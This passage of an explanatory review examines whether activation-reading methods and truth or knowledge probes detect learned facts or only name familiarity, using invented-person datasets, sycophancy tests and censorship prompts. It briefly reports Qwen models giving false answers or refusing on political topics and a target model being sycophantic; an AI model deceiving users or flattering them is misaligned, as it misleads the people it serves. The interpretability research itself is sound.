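Li and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a text-only model the same number of attempts. It scored 19 per cent on both sports and board games, and 0 per cent on both food and drink, where Patchscopes scored 0 and 1 per cent respectively. Some of the remaining gap may again be due to wordy replies that ran past the 20-token limit. The label swap also supports this explanation, because Patchscopes still matched 22 per cent of the shuffled sports and 27 per cent of the shuffled board games when given activations from the target that had learned the original facts.

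Patchscopes scores also depend on how the computer runs the test. Its average on the familiar facts rose from 38 to 49 per cent when the jobs ran one after another instead of in parallel. Small differences between Patchscopes and another method are therefore weak evidence.

### What does a score of zero mean?

A high score on the fantasy version would have been strong evidence of reading the activations, because there is almost no chance of a lucky guess, but a score of zero is harder to interpret.

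The target had learned many of the facts. When Li and colleagues asked it to complete sentences about the invented people, it got 86 per cent of the tokens right for their countries, 92 per cent for music genres and 50 per cent for board games. The original model scored zero on all six attributes, so the target's knowledge came from the fine-tuning.

The verbalizers may have found none of it in the activations, or they may have found something and been unable to put it into words. "Veloria" and "zephyrball" were not in their training data, and each word takes several tokens to spell out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes a similar failure in oracles fine-tuned on a particular concept. A probe could still find the concept in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle failed to turn that representation into a word.

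The facts may also have been absent from the activations the verbalizers received. The target could process the prompt "My name is Gravos Brixuna" without retrieving his country. Li and colleagues chose this prompt because it differed from the training texts and gave no method an advantage, but it may have made retrieval less likely.

A researcher could test the vocabulary explanation by stating "Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria" in the target prompt. A verbalizer that can't produce "Veloria" from those activations is unlikely to produce it when the fact is only in the weights. Offering a choice of several invented countries would make the question easier to answer, but it would also raise the accuracy expected from guessing.

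### Experiments with ten or fewer answers

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer the missing vocabulary. They created 200 fantasy people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They taught the target about all 200 and the verbalizer about 160, then gave the verbalizer LIT training and tested it on the other 40. They also trained a linear probe on activations for the 160 people.

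In another experiment, the verbalizer had this training but the target was an ordinary Llama model that had no information about the fantasy people. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Attribute | LIT, trained target | LIT, untrained target | Patchscopes, trained target | Patchscopes, untrained target | Probe, trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Food | 25 | 45 | 35 | 38 | 38 |
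| Drink | 33 | 28 | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| Music | 23 | 23 | 47 | 42 | 20 |
| Sport | 15 | 26 | 34 | 35 | 25 |
| Board game | 28 | 28 | 43 | 50 | 20 |
| Average | 24 | 27 | 35 | 37 | 25 |

Li and colleagues interpret the trained-target scores as evidence that a verbalizer may need to have the same knowledge as the target before it can describe that knowledge. They also argue that if the verbalizer had reported only what was in the activations, the score for the untrained target should have been zero.

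Guessing could explain both results, because a verbalizer that always answers will score above zero even when the target model has no knowledge of the facts. With ten or fewer values, the most common one must apply to at least a tenth of the people, so always guessing it scores at least 10 per cent. The score is higher if there are fewer than ten values or some are more common than others. Guessing scores even higher with Patchscopes because it makes many attempts.

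The comparison between the trained and untrained targets is the most informative. Both LIT and Patchscopes scored slightly higher on average with the untrained target. With only 40 people in the held-out group, differences of a few points are probably noise, but there is no sign that the trained target's knowledge helped.

Recall by the verbalizer does not fully explain the scores either. Before its LIT training, the verbalizer could produce 93 per cent of the food tokens and 97 per cent of the sport tokens for the people it had learned about. With the untrained target, LIT scored only 45 per cent on food and 26 per cent on sport. The LIT training may have weakened the verbalizer's memory, but a simpler explanation is that it had learned which foods and sports exist in the fantasy world and was guessing among them.

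### Activation oracles on shuffled attributes

Karvonen and colleagues used only the shuffled version, which removes the link between names and attributes but keeps real words that appeared in the oracle's training data. A failure is therefore less likely to result from missing vocabulary than it is in the fantasy version.

The original dataset was not public, so they built their own with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They moved every attribute to a different person, but because several people can share a value, someone may receive the same value they started with. In their example, Ahmed Hassan's country changes from Egypt to Italy, but his favourite music is Arabic pop in both versions. A few answers may therefore still be guessable from the names.

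The oracles were trained to read activations from the original models, not from copies trained on the biographies. For the open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B), accuracy on open questions rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with full training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

These scores are better evidence that the oracle reads the activations than scores from the experiments with ten or fewer possible answers. Many attributes occurred only three to five times among the 100 people, so always giving the same common answer would usually score about 5 per cent. Some sports or games may have been more common, which would raise that score for those questions. Testing the oracle on activations from a second target, trained on a different shuffle, would remove this uncertainty.

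It is unclear why Claude Haiku 3.5 did so much better. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the facts differently, or that its oracle's different training may be responsible. They updated all of that oracle's weights instead of training a small added set, and replaced its activations with the target's instead of adding the two together.

The highest score an oracle could reach is also unknown. The targets answered more than 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50. A target could name someone's favourite sport but often could not confirm it in a yes-or-no question. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the activations may not represent the facts robustly. They also cite the 25 per cent accuracy of Li and colleagues' probes as a sign that the task is hard. But that score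 may be little better than guessing, so it is not a reliable estimate of the highest possible score.

### Removing the activations

A direct test of whether a verbalizer uses the activations is to ask it the same question without them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, did this with prompts about Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs. Qwen models have learned about these subjects but often give false answers or refuse to discuss them. The researchers asked Qwen's oracle whether the target was hiding information.

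| Method | Detected censorship |
|---|---|
| Oracle with activations | 5 of 9 |
| Oracle without activations | 7 of 9 |
| Ordinary Qwen reading the text | 5 of 9 |

The nine trials show that the oracle's correct answers needn't have come from the target. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it had learned the same facts, and its training seems to have made it more willing to state them. Nine trials are too few to show that the activations made the oracle worse. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference abstract of the same work, recommends making the no-activation run a standard check.

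Testing the oracle without activations matters for invented people too. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles*, a forum post, reports that Karvonen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B oracle scored 60 per cent on PersonaQA's yes-or-no questions without any activations. Shuffling should make the names useless as clues, but some attributes may still be more common among true answers than false ones. An oracle that answers "yes" for those attributes would then do better than chance. The post also warns of a suspected bug in the original test, so the 60 per cent isn't directly comparable with the published 69 per cent for the oracle with activations.

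An oracle may simply recover the prompt from the activations, and removing them does not test for this. Jakkli and colleagues therefore gave the target model either a complete logic puzzle or one with information missing, and inserted the same neutral words into its reasoning either way. The oracle received activations for only those words. It classified 59 per cent of the complete puzzles and 57 per cent of the incomplete ones as missing information, and gave both puzzles the same classification in 53 of 54 pairs.

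Oracles do use activations for some purposes. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" signal to the target's activations, the target's reply looked almost unchanged, but the oracle mentioned the sea and a desire for adventure. A model given only the reply did not detect the signal. The oracle was also better than a text-only model at predicting the words that came before the tokens it received. These tests show that the oracle can extract information from activations, but not that this information includes facts the target has learned about someone.

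Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that some yes-or-no tests underestimate oracles. When asked whether the target was being sycophantic (favouring an answer to please the user), the original oracle was right 50 per cent of the time because it tended to say "no" to everything. But when a sycophantic case and an ordinary one were paired at random, it gave "yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case 83 per cent of the time. A researcher using yes-or-no questions about invented people should therefore compare the probabilities as well as the answers.

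### Invented details in newer read-outs

Oracles often give invented answers when they fail to extract the real one. Jakkli and colleagues describe an oracle that was given activations from a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan and produced an answer mentioning fish in a pond. To reduce such errors, Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on questions about what the target would write next that were hard to answer from the text so far. They also supplied activations from five layers and inserted them more strongly. The score for avoiding invented content rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent, though the researchers say the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

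Natural language autoencoders use a different kind of training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, combine a verbalizer with a reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from the verbalizer's description. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

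$$\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$$

This requires no labelled answers, but it also doesn't require every claim in the description to be true. The researchers found that many descriptions had the right theme but the wrong details, such as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to compare such claims with the source text. For four released autoencoders, the text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims. In three autoencoders that the researchers trained themselves, this share rose as reconstruction improved. One source text gave the musician Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was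 about someone's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Rare names may cause problems similar to those caused by PersonaQA's fantasy words, because the verbalizer can describe the kind of fact but not its content.

Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for any particular detail. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a description could pick out its own activation from 40 candidates 95 per cent of the time. But the method ranked a true description above a fluent description of the same activation with one or more false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time. A false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for a description of another activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a sentence can identify an activation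 without explaining what it does. In PersonaQA, a description might identify Mohammad Aziz's activation equally well whether it placed him in France or Pakistan.

Two changes to training reduce invented content. Lek and colleagues reward descriptions that help recover an activation from noisy versions of it, which limits the rise in unsupported claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) add a short final stage in which a language model rewards claims it can verify and penalises those it can disprove. This made the descriptions more accurate, but applying the same rewards throughout training made them vague.

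Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions of a model's activations can be more useful to it than the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read only the original text. The information wasn't privileged, though, because Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, identified all three much better from the text alone.

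None of these accuracy measures can replace PersonaQA, because they check claims against the text. If a target had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and a verbalizer correctly reported this from "My name is Mohammad Aziz", Lek and colleagues' test would count the claim as unsupported. The final training stage would not reward it either, because nothing in the prompt confirms it.

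## Do truth and knowledge probes respond to the fact or to the familiarity of the name?

A probe returns only a score or a label, so it can't invent details as a verbalizer can, but it may still measure something other than what the researcher intended. If every fact the model lacks is about something with an unfamiliar name, a probe can identify the missing facts just by detecting unfamiliar names.

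### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, a researcher runs the target model on statements such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France" (true) and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" (false). The researcher usually saves the last token's activation at one layer. The simplest method, the mean-difference probe, takes the average activation for true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average for false ones, $\mu^-$:

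$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The probe scores a new statement by how far its activation lies along the direction θ, and a cut-off divides the scores into true and false.

Such a probe has no class for a statement like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which the model has no grounds to accept or reject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore define three classes. A statement φ is true for a model if *P*(φ | *K*) reaches a threshold, where *K* is what the model has learned, and false if *P*(not φ | *K*) reaches it. If neither probability does, φ belongs to the third class, "neither".

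By this definition, the third class includes any real fact the model never learned, such as the location of an obscure town. Researchers rarely know which facts those are, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used statements about entities with names from their Markov-chain generator for this class.

sAwMIL trains three probes, each of which separates one class from the other two. It first looks for informative tokens anywhere in the statement, rather than assuming that the last token carries the signal. It then keeps the highest-scoring tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Finally, it turns the three scores into probabilities and abstains if the evidence does not clearly favour one class.

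Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements were about the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the definitions of words. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. The table shows results for word definitions (2,520 true statements, 2,480 false and 3,500 neither). It also includes two hypothetical probes, whose scores are calculated from these class sizes.

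| Method | Score on word definitions |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to choose among the three classes | −0.06 to 0.35 |
| Mean-difference probe that can abstain | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| sAwMIL | 0.85 to 0.93 in most models |
| Hypothetical: finds every invented word, guesses between true and false | 0.55 |
| Hypothetical: separates true from false perfectly, splits the invented items evenly between them | 0.51 |

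The sAwMIL scores are far above 0.55, so the method separates both true from false and real from invented. The mean-difference probe's low scores are weaker evidence of how well it detects truth, because even a perfect two-way probe could score only 0.51 if it divided the invented items between its two classes. Much of the gap between the methods may therefore arise because only sAwMIL was trained with invented items.

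### Missing facts or odd names?

In these datasets, the statements that the model can't judge are also the ones with new and unusual names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad strengthened this link in the medical statements by dropping any real drug or disease that never appeared in a set of large reference corpora. This excluded the most obscure real drugs, which would have helped show whether the probe detects missing facts or unfamiliar names.

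sAwMIL also worked better than the other probes on subjects it had not been trained on. That is good evidence for its true and false classes. It is weaker evidence for the third class, because the same generator produced the invented names for all three subjects, and a detector of odd names would transfer too.

A steering experiment, which added a probe's direction to the model's activations, has a similar limit. Steering with sAwMIL's "true" direction changed the probability of correct answers more than that of random words, with a normalised effect of 0.439, compared with 0.155 for the mean-difference direction. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered only with directions for truth, so there is no comparable evidence that the model uses the "neither" direction. They acknowledge that invented entities are a substitute for missing knowledge and that the substitution needs further validation.

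### Features for known and unknown entities

The idea that models have a general signal for recognising entities owes much to Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

For any one activation, most weights $a_j$ are zero. Each direction $d_j$ is usually called a feature and often corresponds to a recognisable property of the text.

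The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 about their attributes. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they then calculated

$$s = \text{share of known entities where it is active} - \text{share of unknown entities where it is active}$$

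They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown entities. In both cases, they chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four entity types, which ruled out features specific to one type, such as a feature for obscure songs.

The unknown entities were real ones from Wikidata, so invented spellings can't explain the result, but obscure real names may still be less common or harder to tokenize than famous ones. The chosen feature was also active on two false titles made of ordinary words: "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song, and "20 Angry Men", presented as a film. These are only examples.

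These features also affected the model's behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it refused to answer almost every question about unknown entities, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The features also affected how strongly later attention heads attended to the name, especially the heads that retrieve attributes.

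Recognising an entity is different from knowing the fact in the question. To study knowledge of the fact, the researchers took questions that a Gemma chat model had answered and looked for a feature that predicted, before the model began answering, whether its answer would be wrong. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that the feature scores a randomly chosen question the model got wrong higher than one it got right, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

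### Famous, obscure and fabricated names

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. It tested 42 famous names, 42 obscure real names and 42 fabricated names for each of four types of entity (athletes, cities, writers and musicians). The fabricated names were plausible in Polish, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz", and roughly as long as the famous ones. Each prompt asked who or what the entity was.

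Brzezinka trained probes on the last token of the prompt, which comes several tokens after the name and so depends less directly on its spelling. He also used two measures that need no training and describe how concentrated a layer's activity is. If $a_i$ is the activity of neuron *i*, the first is

$$\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The first concentration measure equals 1 if one neuron accounts for all the activity and 1/*n* if *n* neurons share it equally. The second is the entropy of the neurons' shares of the activity. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the four models for athletes, using the better of the two concentration measures.

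| Comparison | Concentration | Probe | Number of tokens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and fabricated | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Obscure and fabricated | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Right and wrong answers about famous athletes | 0.68–0.78 | 0.58–0.93 | – |

These scores come from the best layer, and choosing the best layer raises scores even when there is no real difference to detect. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels for famous and fabricated names and repeated the search, the top 5 per cent of scores started at 0.70 to 0.74, so scores near that level are weak evidence.

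The second row is strong evidence that the probes don't depend on fabricated spellings, since all its names are real. The third row shows that the activations also differ between obscure and fabricated names. Brzezinka treats this difference as an upper limit on the effect of spelling and plausibility, because the models may know something about a few of the obscure athletes.

The last row concerns knowledge of the facts rather than the name, and the results are inconsistent. It covers the eight combinations of model and grading rule that had enough right and wrong answers to compare. In several of them, the scores are no better than shuffled labels could produce.

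The models' answers show the same separation between recognising a name and knowing facts about the person. Under strict grading, the smallest model gave fully correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about 19. Under a more lenient rule, the counts were 6 and 33. One typical error was crediting the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. Yet the probe separated famous from fabricated names almost perfectly in every model. The answers rarely reflected this signal, with only two refusals and one hedged reply among 2,520 answers about athletes.

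Brzezinka also found that the wording of the question can affect a probe. Probes transferred well between entity types, except to or from cities, where the question began with "what" instead of "who". When he used the same neutral wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers separated famous from fabricated cities almost perfectly.

### Perfect detection without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even cleaner separation between real and fake entities. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B a set of 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets of questions with an AUROC of 1.

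However, the length of the name's input vector alone classified 83 per cent of the entities correctly. The model looks up this vector before it does any computation, so much of the distinction was available from the tokens themselves. A single attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUROC of 0.993. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence against a purely superficial signal. The result shows that the head responds to more than whether an entity exists, but common names appear more often in the training text, so the head may be responding to familiarity rather than stored facts.

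They then compared the direction that detects fake entities with one that promotes refusals. The cosine between them was 0.12, or about 83 degrees, so they were nearly at right angles. A second detector, built only from activations, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often. The two detectors were also nearly at right angles to each other (0.11), although both separated real from fake almost perfectly. A perfect score therefore doesn't show which signal the model uses, or even that there is only one.

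Galeone and colleagues strengthened a feature that responded to unrecognised names, by up to 50 times, and the number of refusals did not change. This seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues, who made the same chat model refuse by strengthening one feature. But the Galeone feature came from layer 22, whereas the best features in the earlier study came from the middle layers, and the procedures also differed. Two features can separate the same names but affect the model's answers differently.

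The study also used a stress test of 115 questions to check whether steering the model towards refusal would affect its answers about real entities. The steering direction combined the detection direction with a smaller part of the refusal direction.

| Type of question | Number | Result without steering | Result with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented name (Karvistan) | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
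| More plausible invention (the Treaty of Valmora) | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Well-known real fact | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real fact (the capital of Nauru) | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real name that sounds invented (Vanuatu) | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The last group would be especially useful for testing a detector, because a probe that responds to odd names should classify Vanuatu as fake, while one that responds to familiarity should classify it as real. But Galeone and colleagues used these ten questions only to test the steering. The unchanged accuracy shows that steering did little harm to these answers, but it doesn't show which kind of detector they had built.

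### Fictional entities and the stability of beliefs

Famous fictional entities can have strange names that a model has still seen many times. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared such entities with invented ones in 21 open models. One fictional statement placed Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean. One set of invented names roughly matched the letter-pair distribution of the fictional names, and another matched that of the names in the true and false statements.

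They measured how much a model's judgments of true statements changed when other, unrelated statements counted as true:

1. Find $B_0$, the set of true statements that the model classifies as true.
2. Choose a group of fictional or invented statements to treat as true. In the prompting test, place 100 of them before each question. In the probe test, retrain the probe with the whole group labelled true.
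3. Repeat the classification to find $B_1$, the true statements that the model still classifies as true.
4. Calculate the retraction rate, the share of $B_0$ that is missing from $B_1$:

$$\rho = \frac{|B_0 \setminus B_1|}{|B_0|}$$

If a model accepts 80 true statements at first and no longer accepts 30 of them after reading the context, the rate is 37.5 per cent. The table shows median rates across models in the prompting test.

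| Statements in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, letter pairs like real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, letter pairs like fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, true within the story | 17% | 29% |

The difference between invented and fictional statements was less clear for medical uses. With probes, the rates were below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medical uses and 8 per cent for words, and their order varied.

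Matching the letter pairs makes it unlikely that unusual spelling alone explains the difference, but the statements also differ in content. The one about Bikini Bottom mentions a real ocean, whereas both names in "The city of Eustapor is located in Oklanian" are invented, so a prompt with 100 sentences like the second contains much less meaningful text. The retraction rate also counts "neither true nor false" as a retraction, and reading a page of nonsense may make a model more likely to choose that answer without changing what it has stored about real cities. The much smaller changes in the probe test fit this explanation, although retraining a probe is a very different intervention from adding text to a prompt.

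A follow-up measures something different. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, ask how well each belief holds up alongside the other statements that the model doesn't reject. They first use sAwMIL to sort statements into beliefs (true), disbeliefs (false) and suspended beliefs (neither). The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the beliefs. For a belief *P* and another statement *x* that is not a disbelief, they probe the model's activations for the sentence "Given *x*, *P*" to estimate *P*'s probability. The stability of *P* is the share of these statements for which the probability stays above the threshold:

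$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x \text{ tested}}$$

Across 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median of the models' average scores was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medical uses. A belief's own probability explained only 39 to 47 per cent of the variation. The researchers also paired beliefs of similar probability and challenged the model three times about each one. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence moved more on average for the less stable belief, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11.

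The follow-up uses invented entities but no famous fictional ones, so it can't test the earlier result about familiarity. Invented entities may also affect the new score. If a model correctly suspends belief about Norminsk, its tests will include sentences such as "Given that Norminsk is in Jamoates, Surat is in India." A belief could then seem unstable because an odd name disturbed the probe. Calculating γ separately for real and invented *x* would show the size of this effect.

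### What counterfactual items confound instead

Counterfactual items avoid the problem of odd names because the true and false versions use the same name, as in "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is in Ecuador". The city statements of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad follow this pattern, which makes their separation of true from false easier to interpret than their third class.

But Riga and Latvia also appear together in far more texts than Riga and Ecuador. A probe may therefore detect that "Ecuador" is surprising after "Riga", rather than that the statement is false. Dies and colleagues found evidence that truth and probability are linked in this way. On average, models gave the final name or term the highest probability in true statements, followed by false, fictional and invented ones.

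Negation helps to separate truth from the familiarity of the pair.

| Statement | True? | Familiar pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | Yes | Yes |
| Riga is in Ecuador | No | No |
| Riga is not in Latvia | No | Yes |
| Riga is not in Ecuador | Yes | No |

A probe that responds only to familiar pairs gets the first two statements right and the last two wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad included affirmative and negated statements in nearly equal numbers, and such a probe would classify exactly half of their 5,500 true and false city statements correctly. Their results for true and false statements therefore can't come only from familiar pairs. However, the probe could still be responding to how probable the model considers the whole sentence, because a model may assign some negated sentences a higher probability than others. It would be useful to also test false statements that people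 often repeat, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and true facts that few texts mention.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

The studies above already contain most of the necessary comparisons, but none of them uses all six.

| Comparison | What it can show | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and obscure real names | Whether a probe works without invented spellings | Ferrando and colleagues; Brzezinka; Galeone and colleagues |
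| Obscure and fabricated names | Whether spelling or a few stored facts still matter when both names are unfamiliar | Brzezinka |
| Right and wrong answers about familiar entities | Whether a probe detects the fact as well as the name | Brzezinka |
| Famous fictional and invented names with similar letter pairs | Whether familiarity matters when neither entity is real | Dies and colleagues (2025) |
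| Odd-sounding real names and invented ones | Whether a probe mistakes odd names for unfamiliar ones | Galeone and colleagues, for steering only |
| Affirmative and negated statements | Whether a probe detects truth or a familiar pair | Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad |

Comparing a model's right and wrong answers about familiar entities is the most direct test of whether a probe detects knowledge of a fact, and it produced the weakest results. Even in this comparison, the entities in the two groups may differ in fame, since models probably answer more questions correctly about the best-known people.

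Fine-tuning could separate familiarity with a name from knowledge of a fact about the person. A researcher could randomly assign invented names to three groups, then train the model on texts that state where the people in the first group live. Other texts would mention the second group equally often without saying where they live, and the third group would not appear at all. A probe for familiarity should separate the first two groups from the third, while a probe for the fact should separate the first group from the other two. With enough names, random assignment would make spelling similar across the groups, and a probe of the model before fine-tuning should find no difference between the groups.
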